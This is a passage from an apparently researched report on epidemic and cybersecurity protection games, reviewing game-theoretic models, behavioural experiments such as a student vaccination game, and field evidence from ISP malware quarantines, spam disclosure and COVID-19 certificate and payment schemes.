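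### A government that plans for people's response

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader moves first, knowing that the others will respond in their own interest. In a *mean-field game*, a very large number of players each respond to the average behaviour of the rest, which no single player can change. Economists and mathematicians combine the two to model a government that announces a policy and a population that reacts to it. These players look ahead and weigh the future harm of an infection, unlike the people in the earlier models in this section.

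In 2022, Aurell, Carmona, Dayanıklı and Laurière applied this approach to epidemics to find the best incentives for people to limit the spread. *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026) added vaccination and a budget that the government draws down over time.

In their game, the government announces a recommended level of social contact for susceptible, infected and recovered people, and sets the vaccination rate. A level of 1 means no restriction. People choose their own level of contact and bear a cost that grows with the square of their departure from the guideline. A susceptible person chooses

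contact level = guideline − βZΔ/2

where Z is the infected share multiplied by the contact level of infected people, and Δ is how much an infection would add to the person's future costs. With β = 0.5, a guideline of 0.8, Z = 0.06 and Δ = 10, this gives 0.65. Infected people follow their guideline exactly, because avoiding contact no longer protects them and departing from the guideline is costly. The government therefore has most direct control over the people who spread the disease.

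Liu and Dayanıklı simulated a 70-day outbreak that began with 5 per cent of people infected. They compared the government's best policy with two alternatives, one with almost no regulation and a light policy that followed health authorities' recommendations throughout. Infection was lower under the best policy than under either alternative. Under the best policy, the government spent more of its money on vaccination than under the light policy, especially early on, and generally less on distancing, and it ended with a much smaller deficit. The vaccination rate under the best policy fell over time and finished below the recommended level.

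Liu and Dayanıklı conclude that governments should act early, but the weights in their simulation may explain much of this result. If 30 per cent of people had been infected on all 70 days, the government's cost would have risen by only about 0.006. Overspending the initial budget by a tenth would have added 0.01. At the recommended levels, regulating an infected person cost 0.08 a day, compared with 0.02 for a susceptible person and 0.005 for a recovered one. Early vaccination was therefore a way to save money later, and a government that gave more weight to illness might divide its budget differently. Liu and Dayanıklı say that their results depend strongly on the chosen values.

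The budget is a soft limit, since the government can overspend at a penalty. The proof that the equations have a single solution holds only if the period is short enough, and the calculation can fail when the budget is very small or vaccines are very expensive. People can't refuse vaccination in this model, so it leaves out the free riding that undermines voluntary programmes.

### Old data and wrong rates

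The payment mechanism suits a disease that will circulate for years, in a population whose choices the planner can observe and reward. It needs current figures for infection, immunity and behaviour, and the stability proof assumes the planner has them. In the example above, if everyone wears a mask, infection at first grows by about 10 per cent a day, so figures that are ten days old understate it by a factor of 2.7. If nobody takes precautions, the factor is 7.4. With such a delay, the system may not converge, and infection may exceed the limit on its peak. Immunity is particularly hard to track, because many infections go unrecorded.

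This delay differs from the infrequent updates in the computer worm model. Users in that model received information rarely, but it was correct when it arrived, and infection was lower because they left their protection on between updates. A planner who acts on old figures does not get this benefit.

The mechanism can also miss its target if the planner misjudges the disease. Suppose the planner in the example has a budget of 2 and believes that infections last 10 days, when they last 12.5. The numbers of infected and immune people are then both higher than the planner's formula predicts, which raises q and rewards riskier behaviour. With υ = 1, the payments stop changing when the transmission rate is about 0.24, well above the target of 0.175, and lasting infection is 3.9 per cent instead of 3.2. With υ² = 10, the rate is about 0.184, so a planner who is unsure how long infections last has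 a reason to choose a high υ.

A Stackelberg plan suits a single short wave, when a government has to divide a fixed budget and can commit to a policy in advance. It needs no data once the outbreak has begun, so reporting delays don't affect it. But the government in Liu and Dayanıklı's model can't change its schedule if the disease turns out to be more contagious than expected, or if people care less about infection than assumed. It could recalculate the plan every few weeks from new data, but people who expected this would have less reason to rely on the announced policy, and the model does not include that response.

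## Testing whether people respond as the models assume

Most of the fees and payments described so far suit people who know their risk of infection and care only about their own costs. But people may misjudge the risk, worry about their friends, copy their neighbours or expect the worst of everyone else. Theorists have worked out how each of these changes the outcome, and economists have watched students play protection games for small sums of money.

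### Misjudging risk

People tend to treat small risks as larger than they are and large risks as smaller. Hota and Sundaram describe this tendency with a curve that Prelec proposed in 1998:

w(x) = exp(−(−ln x)^α)

Here x is the true probability and w(x) is the probability on which a person acts. The two are equal if α is 1, and a smaller α means a stronger distortion. At α = 0.5, a person treats a 2 per cent risk as 14 per cent and a 99 per cent risk as 90 per cent. For any α, w(x) equals x when x is 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

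When nodes can choose only between full immunity and none, the effect of misjudging risk depends on the price of protection. *Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making* proves that if protection costs more than about 37 per cent of the restoring cost, fewer nodes buy it than if they judged the risk accurately, and if it costs less, more do. This is because nodes buy protection until the risk they perceive roughly matches the price, and at a high price that is a high risk, which they underestimate. The result holds however the links are distributed among the nodes.

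The table shows the effect on the fully linked network of 101 nodes from earlier, with τ = 0.03, H = 1 and α = 0.5. The optimum leaves 34 nodes unprotected at all three prices.

| Price of protection | Unprotected if nodes judge risk accurately | Unprotected if nodes misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 56 | 59 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 101 |

At a price of 0.1, misjudgement removes the shortfall completely. At 0.6, it stops anyone from buying.

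A fee is also easier to set when nodes overestimate a small risk. At the price of 0.4, only a fee between about 0.38 and 0.40 reached the optimum. If nodes treat the 2 per cent risk of going unprotected at the optimum as 14 per cent, any fee between about 0.26 and 0.40 works.

When protection is expensive, even hubs may not buy it. At a price of 0.9, a node with α = 0.5 buys protection only once it is infected almost 99 per cent of the time. On networks with a few large hubs, nodes can then need many times more links before they buy protection than they would if they judged the risk accurately.

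The opposite happens if nodes choose how fast to recover. Nodes that judge risk accurately spend nothing once the price is high enough, but Hota and Sundaram prove that nodes that misjudge it spend something at any price. A little spending lowers the risk from 100 per cent to, say, 99, and a node that treats 99 per cent as 90 thinks it has gained a lot. A designer therefore has to know whether people can buy protection in small amounts before predicting whether misjudgement will raise or lower demand.

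Defenders who misjudge risk can also put protection in the wrong place. Suppose an attacker must pass a gateway and then take either of two routes to reach a server. The defender has two units to spend, and spending x units at any point cuts the attacker's chance of passing it to e^(−x). With both units at the gateway, the attack succeeds 14 per cent of the time. With one unit at the gateway and half a unit on each route, it succeeds 22 per cent of the time. But a defender who misjudges the chance at each point, with α = 0.5, would estimate these chances at 24 and 18 per cent and choose the second plan, which is worse. Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, study experimentally how people spread defences over a network to protect one critical node. They point out that biased decisions are especially harmful if that node is essential infrastructure.

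### Caring about friends

People may also buy protection partly to benefit others. *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship* (Meier, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) adds this motive to the inoculation game by having each node minimise its own expected cost plus a fraction of its direct neighbours' expected costs. The fraction is 0 for a selfish node and 1 for a node that weighs each neighbour's cost as heavily as its own.

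They define the *windfall of friendship* as the total cost of the worst selfish equilibrium divided by that of the worst equilibrium among friends. They prove it is never below 1, so caring cannot make the worst outcome worse. On a fully linked network it is at most 4/3. For example, if such a network has 100 nodes and protection is priced at the loss from infection, selfish nodes can all go unprotected, and the total cost is 100 times that price. If they care fully about one another, half of them buy protection and the total falls to 75 times the price. On a star, the windfall can grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

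Caring more does not always help more, however. Take a star with 100 nodes, an infection loss of 100 and a price of 3.25, and apply the two levels of care that Meier and colleagues use in their proof:

| Weight on each neighbour's cost | Who buys protection in the worst equilibrium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 outer nodes | 324 |
| 1/8 | the hub alone | 102 |
| 3/4 | 98 outer nodes | 323 |

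At a weight of 1/8, two outer nodes would remain unprotected if the hub did not buy protection. The hub would then expect to lose 3, and its protection would also save each of those two neighbours 2. The hub counts an eighth of their combined savings of 4, so protection is worth 3.5 to it, which is more than the price. The hub therefore buys, and the outer nodes no longer need to.

At a weight of 3/4, the outer nodes care so much about the hub that all but one buy protection to keep it safe. Protection is then worth only 2.75 to the hub, so the hub doesn't buy it. The good equilibrium, with only the hub protected, still exists, but the nodes may never reach it. A designer therefore can't assume that appealing to people's concern for others will put protection where it does the most good.

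This reversal depends on a node caring just as much about each friend when it has many as when it has few. Meier and colleagues find that more care never reduces the windfall if each friend matters less as the number of friends grows. In their simulations, friendship also has the drawback that nodes generally take longer to settle on an equilibrium.

### Copying neighbours

A node in the inoculation game has to know the size of its whole cluster to find its best choice. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) models nodes that see only how their direct neighbours are doing. The nodes play repeatedly and tend to copy neighbours with lower costs, but occasionally switch at random, at a rate called the *mutation rate*. The *evolutionary price of anarchy* is the long-run average cost divided by the optimal cost.

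When every node is linked to every other, play stays close to the Nash equilibrium. With 30 nodes and protection priced at half the loss from infection, the most common state has 15 protected nodes, as the standard theory predicts.

On a star network, the players are rarely at an equilibrium. The outer nodes can copy only the hub, so they hardly ever reach the optimum, in which the hub is protected and they are not. If nobody is protected, the hub has no protected neighbour to copy. If the hub and one outer node are protected, that outer node has no unprotected neighbour to copy. The players can reach the optimum only when one of them switches at random, and copying soon moves them away from it.

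In an example with 12 nodes, where protection costs a third of the infection loss, the costly equilibrium has eight protected outer nodes. During play, only four or five outer nodes are protected most of the time, and the hub is unprotected. If infection costs 12 and protection costs 4, the total cost to the network is 80 with four protected outer nodes and 69 with five, compared with 48 in the costly equilibrium and 15 at the optimum.

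Chatterjee and colleagues find that the evolutionary price of anarchy on a star network is at least as high as the ordinary one when the mutation rate is below about 0.005. At higher rates of random switching, it can be slightly lower. If people learn by copying, a designer who calculates the shortfall from the worst Nash equilibrium may therefore underestimate it. Telling outer nodes how exposed they are would not be enough, because protecting the network depends on the hub acting differently from every node it can see.

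### Assuming the worst

Some people may protect themselves because they assume nobody else will. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) ask whether people who see every interaction as a contest harm themselves by acting on that view when cooperation would serve them better. Such a player follows the *maximin* rule, choosing the action whose worst possible result is best.

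In one of their examples, two players share a system. Each player chooses a probability x that its own safeguard works, at a cost of (c/2)x². If at least one safeguard works, the system is safe and each player gains V. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose V/(V + c), because each relies partly on the other. A maximin player assumes the other will contribute nothing and chooses V/c, or 1 if V exceeds c.

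Suppose V is 500 and c is 1,000. Nash players each choose a probability of one-third, and each gains 222 after costs. Two maximin players each choose one-half and gain 250, the best the pair can do on average, because their pessimism happens to cancel out the free riding.

Both players gain more by playing maximin than at the Nash equilibrium as long as V/c is below (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.78. Above that, they buy so much protection that they do worse. At V = 900, each maximin player chooses a probability of 0.9 and gains 486, compared with 538 at the Nash equilibrium.

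The gain also depends on both players being pessimists. At V = 500, a partner who knows that the pessimist will choose one-half does best to choose only one-quarter. The partner then gains 281, while the pessimist gains 188, less than it would at the Nash equilibrium. A designer who told pessimists how much protection others were buying could also weaken protection if the pessimists responded by free riding.

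### A vaccination game with 269 students

In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) tested free riding directly. In 2008, they had 269 undergraduates at Rutgers University play a computer game in 29 groups of eight to ten. Each player started with 2,000 points, worth $10, and decided in each of 24 rounds whether to buy a vaccine against "influenza". All players in a group decided at the same time. After each round, players learned how many in their group had bought the vaccine and how many had caught the disease.

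The vaccine cost 20 or 60 points and halved both the risk of infection and the loss from it. Unvaccinated players playing a young person lost 100 points if infected, and those playing an elderly person lost 150 or 400, depending on how severe the disease was in that round. Price, severity and risk each had two levels, and each of the eight combinations lasted three rounds.

An unvaccinated player's risk of infection fell sharply once enough of the group was vaccinated. In the low-risk rounds, it was 70 per cent if a tenth of the group was vaccinated, but only 10 per cent if a fifth was. In the high-risk rounds, the same drop came as vaccination rose from 60 to 70 per cent.

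We can use these payoffs to calculate what selfish players would do. Consider a young player in a group of ten, in a low-risk round where the vaccine costs 20 points. If one other player is vaccinated, the young player expects to lose 22.5 points with the vaccine and 70 without it, so buying is better. If two others are vaccinated, the expected losses are 21.5 points with the vaccine and 10 without it, so not buying is better. At equilibrium, therefore, two players buy the vaccine. The table shows the equilibrium for each condition in a group of ten, half of them in the elderly role, alongside the average vaccination rates that Ibuka and colleagues observed.

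| Rounds | Equilibrium | Optimum | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 22.5% | 35% | 40% |
| High risk | 70% | 77.5% | 67% |
| Vaccine costs 20 points | 47.5% | 62.5% | 58% |
| Vaccine costs 60 points | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| All rounds | 46% | 56% | 53% |

On average, the students bought more vaccine than selfish players would have, and nearly as much as the optimum. In the low-risk rounds, they bought slightly more than the optimum. The comparison is approximate because some groups had fewer than ten players and the roles were assigned at random.

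Even if the right number of players buy the vaccine on average, the group can still do badly. If each of ten players independently buys it with a probability of 40 per cent, in a low-risk round with a mild disease and a 20-point price, the group would lose about 145 points per round on average, compared with 90 if exactly four bought it. Most of the difference comes from the one round in twenty or so in which fewer than two players buy. The group loses about as much at the equilibrium, so haphazard choices could cancel the whole benefit of the extra vaccination.

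The students did free-ride, but only mildly. As the share of others vaccinated in the previous round rose from zero to 100 per cent, a player's probability of buying fell by 19 percentage points. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent would lower it by about four points. A purely selfish player who expected the others to repeat their choices would instead switch abruptly from buying to not buying at the vaccination rate where the risk drops. The 19-point figure comes from a statistical model that controls for price, risk, severity and role. It is weaker evidence than the comparisons of price and risk because the experimenters did not set the others' vaccination rate.

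Players who had caught the disease more often in earlier rounds were more likely to buy the vaccine. But the share of other players infected in the previous round had no statistically significant effect after controlling for their vaccination rate. This casts some doubt on the models in which people start and stop protecting themselves based on the latest infection level. If people react mainly to their own infections, publishing infection figures may change behavior less than those models predict.

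The price difference is the closest this experiment comes to testing a subsidy. Making the vaccine two-thirds cheaper raised vaccination from 49 to 58 per cent. This modest rise was still larger than the 2.5-point rise between the two equilibria in the table. The equilibrium hardly moves because the sharp drop in risk largely determines how many selfish players buy, whatever the price. A designer who relied on the equilibrium would have expected a subsidy to have almost no effect.

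### Attitudes and coordination

Differences between people also matter. *I-Vax*, another interactive vaccination game, was tested in experiments with 96 and 84 participants. The review *Digital Gamification to Enhance Vaccine Knowledge and Uptake* reports that players who cared more about others were more likely to get vaccinated. Players with a positive attitude to vaccination got vaccinated more often and kept doing so, while those with a neutral attitude switched more. Players who suffered side effects in the game were more likely to change their attitude.

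A fee can most easily influence the players who switch. It would barely change the behavior of people who always get vaccinated, so a population's average response can hide a strong response from a small part of it.

Vaccination games mostly involve strategic substitutes. In *Interdependent security experiments*, Shafran tested strategic complements, using a game in which players could pay to reduce a risk that also depended on what the others did. The game had two equilibria, and players rarely reached the better one, in which everyone paid. They did so slightly more often in similar coordination games without the decision about risk, which suggests that most of the difficulty lay in coordinating rather than in thinking about a possible loss.

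The airline baggage game at a price of 190 also has a good and a bad equilibrium. If real players behave like Shafran's, a designer shouldn't expect them to reach the good one by themselves, even though everyone would gain from it.

### Small stakes and student players

In the influenza game, the vaccine cost students 10 or 30 cents, and even a severe infection cost a player in the elderly role only 2 dollars. Students took home 7.60 dollars on average. With so little at stake, some may have chosen carelessly, which could have pushed vaccination up or down. Others may have bought the vaccine because it seemed the right thing to do, which would have pushed it up. The results therefore give little idea of how a firm would respond to a fee of thousands of dollars.

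The players also had a table showing the exact risk at each level of vaccination, whereas the owner of a computer has to guess. They played 24 influenza "seasons" in half an hour or less, which gave them far more practice than anyone gets with real vaccines. Vaccination started at 67 per cent and fell soon afterwards, so the first few rounds may be a better guide than the later ones to a decision that people make once a year.

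The "elderly" players were students too. They vaccinated more often than the "young" players (62 per cent compared with 47), which shows that people respond to larger losses, but not how older people behave. The game also had no network. Everyone in a group faced the same table of risks, so the results can't show whether a hub protects itself when its neighbours need it to.

### What to measure before fixing a fee

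A designer should first measure how many nodes already have protection, rather than assume the selfish equilibrium. In the low-risk rounds of the influenza game, actual vaccination was already five points above the optimum, so a fee that raised it further would probably have been wasteful. The calculated equilibrium, which was 12.5 points below the optimum, would have suggested that a fee was justified. The designer should also record how much the level varies over time and which nodes have protection, since an average can hide both harmful lapses and unprotected hubs.

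The designer also needs to know what protection costs people, including the money value of their time and inconvenience. This cost sets the upper limit for a useful fee, however well or badly people judge the risk. The lower limit depends on how they perceive small risks. To estimate this, the designer can ask people what they would pay for protection at several stated levels of risk, preferably with real money at stake.

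Knowing what people react to also helps in choosing a policy. If they respond to their own infections, many will protect themselves only after being infected, and a fee gives them a reason to act earlier. If they copy their neighbours, persuading a few well-placed nodes may increase protection more than charging everyone. If they protect themselves because they expect others not to, news of a successful fee may lead some of them to drop their protection.

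The designer can offer different prices to randomly chosen groups and compare how many people in each buy protection. The groups should be separate enough that protection in one does not change the risk in another. Otherwise, free riding between them would distort the comparison. The prices should also span the range that the planned fee would create, because people may respond differently to a 20-cent difference than to a much larger one.

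## Enforcing penalties: evidence from computer networks and vaccination

The students in the influenza game could lose a few dollars at most. Internet providers and governments have imposed heavier penalties on people and firms by cutting off connections, publishing security records and barring unvaccinated people from restaurants. They did not set out to test a protection game, but several of their measures closely resemble an infection charge, a fee on the unprotected or a subsidy.

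### Cutting off infected customers

Mirai is malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as security cameras, video recorders and routers, often by trying their factory passwords. Attackers use the devices mainly against third parties, so an owner may lose very little by leaving a device infected. In the models' terms, the restoring cost H is close to zero and nearly all the harm is an externality.

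A European internet provider raised H by putting infected customers into quarantine. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 websites, including webmail and online banking, and any other address led to a notice explaining how to remove the infection. They could restore their own connection by filling in a form about what they had done. After two quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask the provider's staff to restore it.

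In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 123 of this provider's infected customers into three groups. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if none of three monitoring systems detected Mirai on that connection for another three weeks.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
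| Quarantine and notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine outperformed doing nothing by 18 percentage points, but with so few customers the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 34 points. The email made no detectable difference, perhaps partly because people missed it. Among customers interviewed later, only half of the email group remembered receiving the message, compared with everyone in the quarantine group. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of a notice that nobody could overlook.

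Three-quarters of the untreated customers also got rid of Mirai, probably because it sits in a device's temporary memory and disappears when the owner switches the device off. Quarantine mainly helped by ending the median infection about 2.5 times as fast, which corresponds roughly to multiplying the recovery rate in the SIS model by 2.5.

Reinfection is harder to explain. In the laboratory, Çetin and colleagues restarted seven vulnerable devices and reconnected them to the internet. Six caught Mirai again, with average reinfection times ranging from 2 to 47 minutes. Yet only five of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial showed another infection in the following five months. There was no control group for these customers, so the result doesn't show that quarantine prevents reinfection. The untreated customers who counted as clean in the trial also stayed clean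 for at least three weeks, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

Many quarantined customers took precautions. About 40 per cent told the provider that they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5 per cent of those who got only an email. Disconnecting a device protects by reducing contacts, but the customer loses the use of it. About a third said they had run antivirus software on a computer, which does not clean an infected camera.

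A second trial in the Netherlands had similar results. In 2019, Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues assigned 177 Mirai-infected customers to quarantine, email or a two-week delay (the control group), and interviewed 95 by telephone (*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, 2021). Of the 50 interviewees who had received a notice, 43 got rid of the infection, compared with 23 of the 45 who had not. A mail failure left only 16 people in the email group, so the trial provides little evidence about email. Quarantined customers were also more likely than the control group to agree to an interview (66 per cent compared with 44), which may have made the two sets of interviewees less alike.

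Penalties work less well when owners can't easily comply. *QSnatch* is malware that infects network storage devices and survives a restart, so the owner has to remove it by hand. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, a field study of 760 customers of an internet provider, estimates that a QSnatch infection has a 30 per cent chance of lasting at least 180 days. By then, most or all of the other malware in the study had gone. A designer shouldn't expect owners to clean up malware of this kind at the rates seen for Mirai.

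### Cutting off customers who were only vulnerable

Quarantine can also work like a fee on the unprotected if the provider applies it before any infection. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied 1,688 customers whose devices answered certain requests from anyone on the internet. Attackers can use such devices to flood a third party with traffic, so here too the owner bears little of the harm.

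Each week, the provider sent notices about this problem using that week's list. It quarantined customers until its 100 places were full, emailed others, and did nothing about the rest. By the following January, 87 per cent of the quarantined customers had fixed the problem, compared with 75 per cent of those who received only an email and 53 per cent of those who received no notice.

The study describes this assignment as more or less random, but a device that was vulnerable for only a day was unlikely to be on the list when notices were assigned. Nearly 30 per cent of the customers without a notice appeared in the data only once, compared with less than 1 per cent of those with one. Many of these single appearances probably came from devices visiting from another network, which were counted as fixed when they left. If all of them did, only about a third of the customers without a notice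 really fixed their devices, and the effect of quarantine was much larger than the published gap of 34 points.

The penalty worked even though customers could end it themselves. Of the 156 who used the form to leave quarantine, 86 per cent had fixed the problem, close to the 90 per cent among those who needed help from staff. Either most people don't lie on such a form, or being cut off once is enough of a warning.

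About 16 per cent of customers who received a notice were still unwilling to fix the device because they didn't want to change how they used it. Their price of protection, C, included losing a feature they valued, and a short quarantine was a smaller loss to them. Raising the penalty would persuade some of them to fix the device, but if keeping the feature benefits them more than it harms others, they are right to keep it.

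### Publishing firms' spam

Most spam comes from infected computers, so a firm that sends a lot of it probably has weak security. Most of the harm falls on the recipients, but publishing how much spam the firm sends also harms the firm by damaging its reputation.

In *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?*, He, Lee and colleagues (2016) tested this on American firms. Brooks, in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, written for the University of Texas, explains that the researchers sorted 7,919 firms into groups of three, matched by industry and size. One firm in each group received no report, one received a private report on its spam and its rank among its peers, and one received a similar report and was told that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

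Over the next six months, the private reports had no effect. The public reports led the quarter of firms that sent the most spam to cut it by a third, but had no effect on firms that sent little. The comparison with private reports separates the effect of publicity from that of information, which the quarantine trials could not do. However, an effect in only one part of the sample is weaker evidence than an effect across all firms. Publicity penalizes a firm only if its customers care, and banks, hospitals and technology companies responded more than others did.

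Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, ran a similar trial with 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. In 2017 they sent half of the firms up to three emails with a link to a public ranking, and reached 565 of those 631. The ranking combined spam with the number of fraudulent websites on a firm's servers. Spam fell significantly. The number of fraudulent websites did not fall overall, although there was weak evidence of a drop among firms that don't sell hosting or internet access. So if a designer publishes several signs of weak security, firms may deal with only some of them. Because the trial combined the emails with the public listing, its results don't show which of the two mattered.

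### Barring the unvaccinated from public places

In 2021, many governments required proof of vaccination at restaurants, stadiums and museums. Requiring a *COVID-19 certificate* acts as a penalty for staying unvaccinated. The penalty is larger for people who go out more often, and zero for those who never go out.

The best evidence comes from Canada, where all ten provinces announced such rules between 5 August and 21 September 2021. *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake* (Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared provinces that had announced a rule with provinces that had not yet done so, adjusting for cases and deaths. An announcement raised weekly first doses by about 66 per cent. The rise came within two weeks, often before the rule took effect, so people responded to the prospect of a penalty.

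By the end of October, the rules had added between 2.4 and 3 percentage points to the share of eligible Canadians with a first dose. About 83 per cent already had one when the provinces announced the rules, so roughly one in six of the remaining people got vaccinated because of them. The estimates for single provinces are less reliable. In Alberta, weekly doses rose by over 300 per cent, but the province was also giving out 100-dollar debit cards for part of that time.

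France, Italy and Germany each had a single national rule, so researchers had to estimate how many people would have been vaccinated without it. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* covers the same three countries over a longer period.

| | Gain by 31 October 2021, as a share of eligible people (Karaivanov and colleagues) | Gain by the end of 2021, as a share of the population (*The effect of COVID certificates*) |
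|---|---|---|
| France | 8.0 points | 13.0 points (9.7 to 14.9) |
| Italy | 12.1 points | 9.7 points (5.4 to 12.3) |
| Germany | 4.7 points | 6.2 points (2.6 to 6.9) |

Both sets of estimates show substantial gains, but they differ on whether France or Italy gained more. The University of Oxford reports that a third study, led by Melinda Mills, found large increases in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, but no significant effect in Germany, where many people already had the vaccine, or in Denmark, where supplies were short. That study covered only the period from 20 days before a rule to 40 days after it. In *The effect of COVID certificates*, the German gain becomes significant only in late November, when the government extended the rule to workplaces. It may have taken a ban from work, rather than just from restaurants, to persuade the Germans who were still unvaccinated.

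Age differences also fit a fee that varies from person to person. Mills's study found the largest increases in vaccination among people under 30, and among those under 20 where the rules covered only nightclubs and large events. This helps a designer if young people have the most contacts, but it does little for older people, who are at greater risk themselves.

*The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a review, found that 12 of 16 studies linked certificates to higher uptake. Some of the 12 measured only what people said they would do. In a Dutch survey, the share willing to be vaccinated was 22 percentage points higher with a certificate rule, well above any of the gains in the table. In an American survey, certificates raised willingness only among people who already wanted one.

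### Compulsory vaccination and fines

There is much less evidence on outright compulsion. Austria was the only European country to make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for all adults, according to *An Overview of Strategies to Improve Vaccination Compliance*. Italy made it compulsory for people over 50, and Greece for people over 60.

*Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe* compares daily vaccine doses before and after mandates and incentives in eight countries. After Italy's mandate, daily doses rose by 1,489 per million people, but the rise was delayed or temporary. After Austria's mandate, they fell by 332 per million. This fall doesn't prove that the mandate discouraged vaccination, because the study doesn't account for changes in the number of doses people needed or differences in information campaigns, and doses also decline once most willing people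 have had theirs.

Austria withdrew its mandate within the year, after what *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue* describes as growing polarisation over the issue. In the models, a node assumes that it will have to pay the fee and compares it with the price of protection. Austrians had good reason to doubt that they would have to pay, so their response is weak evidence of how people react to a fine that a government actually collects.

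Penalties for not vaccinating children have a longer history. The review *Effectiveness of Mandatory and Incentive-Based Routine Childhood Immunization Programs in Europe* reports that Serbia's introduction of sanctions had an immediate negative effect, and suggests that distrust of the state may explain it. A fee can backfire if people take it as a sign that the vaccine is unsafe or that the authorities are hostile, because it then makes vaccination less attractive to them as well as making refusal more expensive. But worries about vaccine safety were also growing in Serbia between 2015 and 2019, so the sanctions may not be the only cause.

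### Paying people to be vaccinated

A Swedish randomised trial by Campos-Mercade and colleagues offered people 200 kronor (about 24 dollars) to be vaccinated against COVID-19. As Karaivanov and colleagues summarise it, the payment raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points from 71.6 per cent, while three kinds of encouragement without money had no effect.

Most of the money in such a scheme goes to people who would have been vaccinated anyway. On these figures, 75.8 per cent of people would collect the payment, and only one in 18 of them would be vaccinated because of it. Each additional vaccination would therefore cost the payer about 430 dollars. But the payments are transfers, so they are not part of the total cost to society. The people who changed their minds did so for 24 dollars, so they valued being vaccinated at most 24 dollars less than going without. Society gains if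 each of these vaccinations is worth more than 24 dollars to other people. The 430 dollars matters mainly because taxes and budgets have costs of their own.

Payments had no effect on vaccination in a trial by Chang and colleagues, which Karaivanov and colleagues also describe. The trial offered 10 or 50 dollars to unvaccinated members of a health plan in a Californian county where 77 per cent of people already had the vaccine. The Californians had turned the vaccine down for months, whereas participants in the Swedish trial were not yet eligible when it began. A small payment can persuade only people who are nearly indifferent, and few of them remain unvaccinated once most people have had the vaccine.

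Greece's cash payments had the largest effect of any incentive in the eight-country comparison, with 1,197 more doses per million people per day. Discounts had no significant effect. These results again come from before-and-after comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

### How much one vaccination protects others

An efficient fee equals the harm that an unprotected person does to others. The certificate studies come closest to measuring this harm, though they measure something broader. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates*, a review, cites estimates that certificates prevented about 32,000 hospital admissions in France, 8,700 in Italy and 5,200 in Germany by raising vaccination. Dividing the gains in uptake by these figures suggests that preventing one admission took about 270 extra vaccinations in France, 650 in Italy and nearly 1,000 in Germany.

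These ratios combine the benefit to the vaccinated person with the benefit to everyone else, and only the second part belongs in the fee. If a hospital admission costs 27,000 euros, each extra vaccination in France saved about 100 euros. Based on that saving, the right fee would be 10 euros if a tenth of the people spared admission were others, and 50 euros if half were. The estimates do not show which share is more accurate. Even the combined benefit varies almost fourfold between neighbouring countries, so a fee that is right for one may be badly wrong for another.

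Effects on the spread of infection are even harder to measure. *The impact of COVID-19 certification mandates on the number of cases* found that after certificates were introduced, cases fell everywhere in the United Kingdom except England. It couldn't separate the effect of certificates from that of other measures governments took at the same time, and it suggests that the arrival of the Omicron variant may help explain the English result. Certificates also keep unvaccinated people out of crowded rooms, which reduces infection even if nobody gets vaccinated in response.

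The computer trials can't measure whether one person's cleanup protects others. They compared customers of the same provider, but Mirai scans the whole internet for targets, so cleaning up forty connections hardly changes anyone else's risk. The trials show that people respond to a penalty, but not that their response makes others safer or leads others to take less care. If others do take less care, this free riding can cancel the effect of a policy that reaches only some nodes, like the subsidy for 30 of the 101 nodes.

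To test the network mechanism, a researcher would have to vary the level of protection around people whose own incentives do not change. The Canadian provinces are one possible setting. If the announcements raised vaccination at different times, and the timing was unrelated to the epidemic, infections among already vaccinated people should have fallen first in the provinces that made announcements earliest. The size of that fall would be a direct estimate of the externality.

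### Where enforcement breaks down

*Undetected infections.* An infection charge gives people a reason to hide infections. Mirai is hard to hide because an infected device keeps scanning the internet for others, which outsiders can see. But the provider's list contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses that a more sensitive monitoring system detected each day. If a provider only ever caught a tenth of infected devices, and these recovered 2.5 times as fast, the average recovery rate would rise by 15 per cent. In practice, repeated lists catch more devices over time. The number of infected addresses in the provider's consumer network fell from about 150 a day to fewer than 80 by the end of the trial, although this fall was not measured against a randomised comparison group.

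The review of childhood vaccination suggests that parents in Moldova can use forged certificates to get round a school entry rule, which might help explain why coverage there was uneven. The review does not count the forgeries. The quarantine form gives a rough measure of false reports. Of the 156 customers who released themselves, 22 still had the vulnerability afterwards. But so did 8 of the 79 who went through the provider's staff, which suggests that most of the 22 had tried to fix it and failed.

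Of the 97 customers the provider quarantined for Mirai before the trial, 13 complained about the disruption and five threatened to cancel their contracts. In interviews, however, 22 per cent of customers said they were satisfied with how the provider had handled the problem, and 12 per cent were dissatisfied or angry.

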